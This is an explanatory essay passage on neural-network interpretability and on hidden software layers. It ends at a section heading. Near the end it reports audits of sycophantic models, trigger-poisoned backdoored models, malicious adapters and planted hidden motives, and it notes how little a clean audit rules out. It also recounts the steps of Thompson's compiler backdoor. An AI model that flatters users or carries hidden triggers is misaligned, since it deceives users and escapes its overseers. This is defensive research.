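Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described networks that did the same sums differently. They called the method above the clock and the new one the pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that a clock network adds the two angles, whereas a pizza network adds the positions of the two points. For example, the midpoint between the points for 50 and 80 lies at the angle for 65, and doubling that angle gives the angle for 130. If the two points are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives only a weak signal, so the network must rely on its other frequencies. Some networks contain both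 methods.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more general method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Since 113 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors like this, but the network's frequencies do something similar. At k = 14, the numbers 9, 17 and 25 get almost the same score, while other frequencies group the numbers differently. Only the right answer is in the top group at every frequency. So the clock and the pizza count as different rules only when they are described in detail.

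A network can also seem to have no simple rule because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. A network that multiplies modulo 113 looked messy when researchers analysed it with the frequencies that suit addition, since nearly all of them appeared to matter. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the network turns multiplication into addition using powers. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 7 is 3⁸ and 9 is 3², so adding the exponents gives their product, 3¹⁰, which is 63. Once the researchers relabelled each number by its exponent, a few frequencies described the network well. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the usual trigonometric rule in a network that gives its answers as images.

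### Arithmetic with many partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic from text that is mostly about other things, and their methods look much less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. When the model works out 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other facts, such as whether the first number is even. No single neuron identifies 158, but their combined effect makes it the most likely answer.

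For each of the four basic operations, the researchers picked the 3,200 neurons that mattered most, and could match 91% of them to simple patterns like these. They then disabled the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the disabled type applied, and fell less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total.

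Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. Each heuristic is easy to state, but a full account would be a very long list, and nobody could prove from it that the model will add correctly. They acknowledge that they sorted the neurons into categories that people find natural. They also studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard for the models to use the digit-by-digit method that children learn.

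*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a neater mechanism in the related model Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, help add numbers whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or plain sums. Their activity follows waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, among other intervals, which suits decimal arithmetic.

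This result and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 looks like a separate rule in a list, but it could be part of a wave that repeats every ten numbers. But the 2024 study covered four operations and larger numbers, so the 28 neurons do not account for its whole list.

The model represents the months as points on a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it does not use that circle when it adds. Someone who saw only the circle could wrongly guess that the model adds six months to August by moving six places round it.

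*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such a general mechanism gives people reason to trust the model on sums it has not seen, provided that the mechanism continues to control the output. That condition matters a lot because, on questions the model got wrong, its activations often contained the right sum, but it failed to convert the sum into a month. For example, the activations contained 30 when the model failed to name the month that comes twenty months after October. Even with steps of a year or less, the model answered only 82% of the month questions correctly, and most of its mistakes came when the answer ran past December.

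### Orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a harder test, because two different short rules predict it well. Kepler described orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Newton later explained them with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of orbits. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict forces, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same search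 found Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

The network clearly had not learned anything it could easily reuse to calculate forces. But it might still have learned a compact rule for orbits, since Kepler predicted them without a concept of gravitational force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *From Kepler to Newton* and found that part of the problem was how Vafa and colleagues had presented positions to the network. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. It learned only a rough map of space.

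Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary coordinates, with some random noise during training. What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could see. With only two, their activations contained an almost exact measure of the gravitational force. This makes sense, because two positions give a planet's speed and direction, and the force supplies the rest:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

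With 100 past positions, the activations instead contained an almost exact description of the ellipse. These networks also predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So a developer who chose the most accurate network would have ended up with Kepler's rule.

Liu and colleagues found both rules with linear probes, which can only test for quantities that a researcher already has in mind. It would be very hard to find a law this way if no physicist had already discovered it. A probe also shows only that a network contains some information, so this evidence is weaker than that from Nanda's experiments, which measured the effects of changing the network.

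### What theory can and cannot rule out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that people sometimes cite as a limit on understanding software. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print the word "refuse". Someone could take any program, delete its printing instructions, and add a final instruction that prints "refuse". Running the checker on the modified program would then show whether the original ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine that, so the checker cannot exist.

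Rice's theorem doesn't rule out understanding a particular program, or building a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". The addition network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, and a computer can try all 12,769 of its inputs in moments. A language model that reads 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs, so trying them all is possible in principle but would take far too much computation. The theorem applies in full to networks with unlimited running time and memory.

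A more encouraging result concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, connects it to the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a network's weights. The theorem covers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. If K is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, and the unit of measurement comes from the smallest step between weights, then for large K

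smallest possible weight norm ≈ K / log₂ K

If the shortest program were a million bits long, the smallest norm would be about 50,000 units. The logarithm appears because both a weight's value and its position in the network carry information.

Developers often use weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. Musat's theorem helps explain why this favours general rules over memorised answers, since a table of answers usually takes a longer program. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. But the theorem is about the best possible network for a function, which ordinary training may not find, and no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Even the shortest possible program may be hard to read, which is why programmers lengthen their code with comments and meaningful names.

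Stein and Raidl, who expect training to stay partly opaque, count grokking among its surprises. Nanda's study partly explains it. Once the researchers knew the final rule, they could measure how much of it the network had learned at each stage. They found that the network learned the rule gradually, mostly before its accuracy on new sums jumped, and that the jump came as weight decay removed the memorised answers. They still could not predict when the jump would happen. Networks that start from different random weights also end up using different frequencies, but researchers can check that this one uses 14 and 35 without knowing why it does.

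### Which tasks have short rules

Unlike most tasks, modular addition follows one formula for every sum, because adding 1 always means moving one place round the circle, wherever one starts. The training examples contained no errors, and weight decay discouraged memorising them. Mathematicians have also used sines and cosines to describe repeating patterns for two centuries, so the right tools were already available.

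Chess endings have exact answers too, but pieces behave differently near the edge of the board, and a difference of one square in a piece's position can turn a win into a draw. A correct rule therefore needs many cases, and people can follow it only if they have concepts that group those cases. Shapiro could borrow such concepts from chess players, but researchers who study a network trained on proteins or human behaviour may have to invent them.

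Most of what large networks do is less regular still. Whether a sentence sounds polite depends on many small facts about words, speakers and situations, and no known symmetry connects them. A network that judges politeness well may have no short rule, even if the tools for examining it improve. Loan decisions also depend on many loosely related facts, but they are noisy enough that one of Rudin's points tables may do about as well as a network.

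## How much of a large language model can be read?

Anyone who wants to read a large language model has to decide which parts of it to describe. The researchers who analyzed the addition network could start from the right answers and school trigonometry, but nobody has an equivalent starting point for explaining how a chatbot chooses its next word. Neurons are the obvious parts to study because the network is built from them. Many researchers stopped studying single neurons for several years, and some have recently gone back to them.

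### More concepts than neurons

InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, has a neuron that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers long treated it as the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explored the usual explanation, which is called superposition. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that if each neuron stood for one concept, a network of 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. The network needs many more, since even recognising dogs takes sub-concepts such as a dog's face. Under the superposition hypothesis, it represents each concept as a different pattern of activity across the same neurons.

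Two neurons can hold five concepts in this way, if the five patterns are spaced evenly around a circle:

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 |
| apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| chair | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer can multiply the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and add the results. For a text about a dog, dog scores 1, apple and rain score 0.31, and heart and chair score −0.81, so a threshold of 0.4 leaves only dog. But if the text is about a dog and a heart, the two patterns add up to activations of 0.19 and 0.59. Dog and heart then score 0.19 each, while apple, which the text never mentions, scores 0.62.

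Superposition works only if the concepts that share neurons rarely occur together. If each concept appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, any two appear together in one text in 10,000. The benefit of representing more concepts could outweigh such rare confusion. Larger networks can represent far more concepts, because thousands of neurons allow an enormous number of patterns that barely overlap.

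Someone who looked only at neuron A would find it active for dogs, apples and rain, with no apparent pattern. If large networks work like this, nobody can understand them by reading one neuron at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

Each concept in the example still has its own pattern, so the sensible thing to do is look for the patterns. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps:

features = max(0, E × activations + b)

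reconstruction = D × features

Training sets the numbers in E, D and b so as to reduce

(distance between activations and reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of the features)

There are many more features than neurons, but the λ term penalizes every active feature, so only a few are active for any one text. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

In 2023 researchers found a feature for God in a toy model with 512 neurons. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

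Enthusiasm faded when people looked more closely. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams mapped the same model and got different maps. A feature that researchers labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Barez and colleagues list other known failures, such as features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training uses a different random seed. The maps were also of little practical use. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford website, notes that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a set of tests for detecting and steering concepts.

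The λ term causes part of the trouble. Suppose that a text about a red apple activates two unrelated patterns, one for red and one for apple, each at strength 1. Two separate features incur a penalty of 2λ. If all features have patterns of the same length, as is usual, a single "red apple" feature can rebuild the same activations at a strength of √2, with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. Training may therefore produce a feature for the combination whether or not the model treats red apples as a concept of their own. The usual summary scores are little help, since experiments on language models with random weights suggest that they often can't show whether an autoencoder has captured anything complex that the model learned.

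### Following a single answer

Even a perfect list of features would show only what information is present at some point in the network. Circuit tracing is an attempt to show how the model uses that information. Researchers train a substitute for the network's layers of neurons. It predicts those layers' outputs from the same inputs, but it is built from sparse features that people can try to name. For one prompt, researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, delete the weak connections and draw a diagram of what is left.

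*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a well-known case in which the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It correctly answered Austin. In their diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. A weaker connection ran directly from Dallas to Austin. The diagram was of a substitute model and might have been wrong about Claude, so the researchers replaced the activity for Texas in Claude itself with activity for California. Claude then answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it worked out the state on the way to the answer.

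The researchers who developed the method gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they thought they had captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They also chose the prompts, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone understands a quarter of the model's behaviour. The method produces a separate diagram for each prompt, and a collection of these diagrams falls far short of explaining the model as a whole.

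### Neurons reconsidered

Researchers may no longer need the substitute. In January 2026 Arora and colleagues traced circuits through a model's own neurons and found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether it chose a singular or a plural verb. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that these circuits were as small and as faithful to the model as circuits built from autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons that handle the step from city to state in questions like the one about Dallas.

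Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, who had himself helped make the case for superposition, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He re-examined the cat and car neuron and concluded that it detects a single thing, a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

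His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron in such a model can have a positive or a negative activation, and he counts each direction as a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. This way of counting is generous, because a neuron that goes up for legal language and down for recipes counts as two poles with one main job each, although most people would say the neuron has two unrelated meanings.

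Readers often compare these results with an earlier failure. In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The two figures measure different things. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to particular words. The 1.7% were the neurons whose explanations scored above 0.7, meaning they accounted for roughly half or more of the variation in activity. The 70% are neurons that a person, with help from modern AI tools, judged to have one main meaning. A neuron could easily meet the newer standard but not the older one, for instance if it mostly detects pointed shapes but responds weakly to many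 other things.

The evidence lacks a comparison that scores the new explanations by the old method. The sample is large enough, since chance alone would move a figure of 70% from 500 neurons by only about four points either way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about claims of a jump from 1.7% to 90%. The 90% figure also comes from a different model and counts poles instead of neurons. Mowshowitz still considers the work an important update about how language models form.

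Neel Nanda was less impressed. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

This objection has some force, because an imaginative person can find a theme in almost any collection of things after seeing it. A description is more trustworthy if it predicts cases its author had not seen. "V shape" does fairly well, since it helps to sort dobermanns from foxes. "Detects iy" does badly, because nobody given that description would expect the neuron to respond to "do it yourself".

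Goodfire has since produced evidence of the right kind. Tigges, Cammarata and others found short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model that predict when those neurons respond strongly, according to Shilov and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire. Weak responses are harder to describe, and a network can add up many of them to reach an answer.

### Neurons that work together

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together, without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text and scored each neuron's influence on the most likely next word:

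influence = size of (activation × slope of the word's log-probability with respect to that activation)

They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and used a clustering program to divide them into groups of up to 128.

A group of neurons then had to pass tests on new texts. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially. Keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers, except a few that are nearly always active, had to leave the prediction mostly unchanged. The researchers also checked that removing the group along with those other neurons substantially disrupted the prediction. Otherwise, the layers might not matter for that text, and any group would seem to be enough to preserve the prediction.

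One group of six neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers concerned, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. On texts that ended in "an", the model gave its most probable next word an average probability of 57%. Removing the six neurons changed that probability by an average of 42 percentage points, while keeping only those six and four always-active neurons changed it by 8. After "Diagnostic services play an", the most probable next word was "essential" with the model intact and "crucial" with the six neurons removed.

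Groups like this passed the tests on 10.3% of new texts, compared with about 3% for groups assembled at random. A group passed if it accounted for what at least one layer contributed to the prediction. When the researchers required the same group to account for twelve or more layers, the share fell to 3.3%. The group for "an" explains why the next word starts with a vowel, but not why it is "essential" instead of "important" or "active".

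Most of the groups have simple functions. Another language model classed 42.3% of them as completing common phrases and 19.5% as suppressing particular words. Only 3.7% seemed to retrieve facts or calculate. Shilov and colleagues warn that some of these labels may be wrong. They also examined neurons only at the last position in each text, so they will have missed groups that pass information between positions. The 10.3% figure is therefore not an upper limit.

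Cammarata's 90% and this 10.3% are compatible because they come from different models, and because it is much easier to say what a neuron responds to than to show that a small set of neurons produces an answer.

### Asking a language model to read the weights

Large models have too many parts for people to inspect by hand, so researchers already use language models for much of this work. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks as plain text. Four of the networks had learned to play a game, and the model named the right game for each.

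*Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, lists more of their results. Astra saw only the middle layers of three small language models, and in every attempt it could tell whether the model had learned Python, English or Japanese in Roman letters. It also repaired a network that drove a simulated car into a ramp, where it stalled. After Astra edited 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights, the car succeeded in all 1,024 trials.

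The result that drew the most attention concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Astra changed 131,072 of its roughly 800 million weights, or 0.016%, and Qwen's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to the Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Qwen had kept repeating its own reasoning, and 93% of its answers reached the length limit of 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words). Using a programming environment and Qwen's answers to practice problems, Astra traced the repetition to a direction in the weights of two layers and corrected it. Afterwards, only 33.1% of the answers reached the limit.

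The edit therefore helped Qwen finish its answers but hardly made it better at mathematics. When Takehi and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which seldom got stuck, they saw no significant improvement, because its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause to correct. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a critic who found that Qwen's gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which include the temperature, a control on how much chance enters into the choice of each word. Changing the temperature without editing the weights would probably have produced part of the gain.

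Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days checking the claims. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each part of a network, both models did no better than chance, so they must have been using the weights. But they mostly used the first layer, which records where each kind of object appears on the board, and a person can see much the same thing in a simple heatmap. The researchers then invented three new games. Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what, and it often named a familiar game that didn't fit.

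Some models seem to have guessed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled game networks, typically with a confidence of 80%.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) includes a control that distinguishes reading a network's weights from guessing. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of networks that had learned to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes in a fixed order. Classes 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles, and the rest are animals. For the control, Ahmed renumbered one network's outputs so that the vehicles became 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly inferred from the weights that those four belonged together, but it named them according to the usual order, and so described cars and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly.

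Something similar happened with a network that sorted satellite pictures with 99.57% accuracy. Claude found a feature for dark green and saw that it favoured one output. That output was for trees, but Claude decided that the network classified animals and that the output must be "frog".

Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and on Claude, so they don't refute what Takehi and colleagues found with Astra. He also gave Claude no calculator or code, and following about 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader. Claude still got some surprising things right. When Ahmed stopped training a network after exactly three updates, Claude could tell that it had stopped after about three. Claude was good at working out properties of the numbers near a network's input and output, and it filled in their meaning from memory.

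Networks that a language model wrote are much easier to read. Astra can write a network that plays the game Breakout, and only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are not zero. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude, separately, to translate this network into ordinary code. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions the researchers tested. But this network is in effect a program that Astra stored as weights, and a network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights. When the task has no obvious program, Astra writes much worse networks. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about half the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape.

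*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study in which Astra, working without tools, reliably read networks of 353 weights but less reliably read those with 3,457. Fazl Barez of Oxford, one of the survey's lead authors, told Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*) that Astra probably has these abilities because it trained on earlier experiments by people. If so, it may do less well on mechanisms that nobody has described yet.

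### Finding a fault and ruling one out

People who worry about a model usually want to know whether it will ever do something harmful, which is harder to establish than what its parts respond to. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two small language models, one of which was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users whatever they said. All four of Astra's attempts to identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone failed. Astra succeeded in all three comparisons when it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which show the earlier words a model draws on.

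Goworek and colleagues tested Astra on models poisoned to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. Astra read the weights as text and ran no code. It identified a small language model poisoned during its original training in 10 runs out of 10, and one poisoned by further training in 7 out of 10. It also identified a malicious adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model, in 23 cases out of 32. But it never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour. An auditor could use such a result as a reason to examine a model more closely, but it would not help much in deciding what to block or in judging whether the behaviour mattered.

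Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in words that an auditor can read. In an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, investigators looked for a motive that researchers had planted in a model. They found it about 12% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

A fourfold improvement is valuable to someone looking for faults, but a clean result still gives little reassurance. If one model in five has a hidden motive and audits never flag a sound model, a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden motive only from 20% to 18%. Ten clean audits would lower it to about 6.5% if they were independent, but they would not be, because the same tool tends to miss the same motive for the same reason each time.

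Auditors also can't easily rule out a behaviour by finding the neurons responsible for it and switching them off. Six neurons make Llama choose a vowel after "an", and one of them can produce most of the effect by itself. An auditor who found that neuron could reasonably mistake it for the whole mechanism, but the model's predictions hardly changed when Shilov and colleagues removed it and left the other five in place.

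## Virtual machines and other software layers that developers do not see

An auditor who understood every weight in a network would know what the network should compute, but the actual output also depends on the runtime layers and the chip it runs on. Programmers have known for decades that reading even an ordinary program is not always enough to tell what it will do.

### One line on its way to the chip

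Suppose that a bank's software, written in Java, contains this line:

balance = balance + payment

The Java compiler turns a line that adds a payment to a balance into several virtual machine instructions, even though the line looks like a single step. The instructions fetch the balance, fetch the payment, add them and store the result. Each layer can handle the line in more than one way.

| Layer | What it does with the line | What it may change |
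|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Translates it into instructions for the virtual machine | Works out fixed sums in advance and leaves out code that can never run |
| Virtual machine | Carries out the instructions one by one or, if the line runs often, translates them for the chip | Merges or reorders steps, or holds the balance in fast temporary storage and writes it back later |
| Operating system | Decides when the program runs and where in memory the balance sits | Pauses the program between one instruction and the next |
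| Chip | Splits the instructions into smaller steps | Carries out some steps early, or delays the moment when other processors see the new balance |

If the program does one thing at a time, none of these changes should affect the result, and they hardly ever do, so programmers can usually ignore the layers. But suppose the balance is 100 and two parts of the program handle payments of 20 and 30 at the same moment. One part fetches 100, and the operating system pauses it there. The other fetches 100, adds 30 and stores 130. When the paused part resumes, it adds 20 to the 100 it fetched earlier and stores 120, so the customer has lost 30.

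Nobody could find this mistake by checking the line's arithmetic. An experienced programmer would still suspect the line, because Java's documentation warns about such cases, and would make one part wait until the other had finished. It is harder to guard against a layer that departs from its own documentation because of a mistake or tampering.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, once hid a back door in a compiler. He explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

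Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version of the compiler translates the source code of the next. Thompson noticed that information can pass from version to version without appearing in the source. His harmless example was the symbol \v, which stands for the vertical tab. At first a programmer has to write in the compiler's source that \v means character number 11. Once that version is running, the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the compiled program already contains the number. Every later version will handle \v correctly, although the source no longer contains the 11.

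He hid the back door in the same way:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that, whenever the compiler translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that opened any account.
2. He made a further change so that, whenever the compiler translated its own source, it inserted both changes again.
3. He compiled and installed this version, then restored the original source.

The back door now left "no trace in source anywhere". A suspicious administrator who rebuilt both programs from clean source would have used the installed compiler, which would have reinserted the back door. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code they have reason to distrust. He added that other layers, down to a chip's microcode, could hide the same trick, and that it would be harder to detect in lower layers.

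The programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original code in 2023 and ran it on a simulated copy of 1970s Unix. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), he reports that it is just 99 lines plus a 20-line script. In the 1970s, Thompson had arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy his altered compiler. A bug in his code made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and eventually got back to a clean version.

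Thompson's warning therefore applies to people who read only the source. In Cox's reconstruction, the clean compiler is 10,724 bytes long and the altered one is 12,918. Anyone who examined the compiled file could find the extra 2,194 bytes, but few people can read a program in that form.

### Question marks in the debugger

Tools for inspecting a running program often cover only one layer. In *Virtual Machines Should Be Invisible*, a talk about joint work with Conrad Irwin, Kell complained that programmers have to use each virtual machine's own debugger. No single tool can follow a program that mixes languages and so passes from one virtual machine to another or into ordinary compiled code.

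A debugger can list the functions that a program is in the middle of running, from the latest back through the ones that called it. It finds their names in a description that the compiler stores with the program, which records where each function and variable sits in memory. That description usually omits the instructions that a virtual machine creates while the program is running. A longer version of the talk, *Virtual machines should be invisible (and might be augmented)*, includes a list that an ordinary debugger produced. The list names the function at the top, which reads input, and the one at the bottom, where the program began, but shows only "??" for the two in between.

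Kell uses "invisible" to mean that programmers should not have to notice which virtual machine they are using. He proposes that virtual machines describe the code and data they create in the standard format that compilers already use, so that one debugger can follow a program through every layer. His own version of Python that works this way was far from complete when he gave the talk, and he said it was an open question how fast it could run.

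The debugger can read every byte of the two unnamed functions and lacks only an explanation of what the bytes are for. The people who wrote the virtual machine could provide that explanation, but the middle layers of a trained network have no authors who could explain them.

### The software that serves a language model

A company that offers a language model runs it on many servers, often with several kinds of chip. Other software sorts the users' requests, processes them in groups and chooses each word from the probabilities the model calculates. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three faults in this surrounding software made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year.

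On 5 August, the software began to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for much longer inputs. This affected only 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the servers shared work raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous message, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Separately, in late August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions.

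The remaining fault involved a compiler. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random from the more likely ones. Anthropic's program calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers. XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU chips, may switch some operations to 32-bit numbers, which suit the chips better. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.4001. The first ranks higher in 32-bit numbers, but in the 16-bit format both probabilities round to the same number, and the program may rank either token first. If one step uses 16 bits and another uses 32, a different token can therefore rank first in each step. This mismatch sometimes removed the most likely token from Claude's options altogether.

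In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely tokens occasionally disappeared, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. A fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes (the number of requests that a server handles together) and certain versions of the model. The error also depended on which operations ran before and after the method, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

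Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single bad token. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Fully understanding Claude's weights would not have helped the engineers much, because the faults were not in the weights.

A server can give different answers to the same prompt even when nothing is broken. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so identical prompts ought to get identical answers, but in practice they often don't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, traces the differences to rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic,

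(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The usual floating-point format keeps about 16 significant digits. Writing out 10²⁰ + 0.1 takes 22, so the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to 10²⁰.

The result of a long sum can depend on how a chip divides the work. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 should equal 0.2, but a single processor core working from left to right gets 0.1. If two cores each add half of the terms, one gets 10²⁰ and the other gets −10²⁰, so the total is 0.

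The software gives each core whole sums when a batch of requests is large enough to keep every core busy, and splits sums between cores when it is not. The number of other people using the service therefore affects the order in which the software adds up the numbers for any one user. Thinking Machines found that a chip repeating the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time, which ruled out the common explanation that the variation came from cores finishing in an unpredictable order. The server would also produce the same results if all its users sent the same requests again, but no user can arrange that.

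The company tested this by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City. When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. These routines were slower. A test job on a smaller model took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines and 42 seconds after an improvement.

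Both birthplaces are correct, and rounding will seldom change an answer's meaning. Rounding can do more damage during training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's practice answers and another uses them to adjust the weights. The two programs may calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In a Thinking Machines experiment, the model's scores collapsed partway through training when the researchers ignored this difference. Training went smoothly when they corrected for it or made the two programs agree exactly. So a layer that hardly anyone looks at can affect what a network learns as well as how it runs.

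### Whether a virtual machine causes anything

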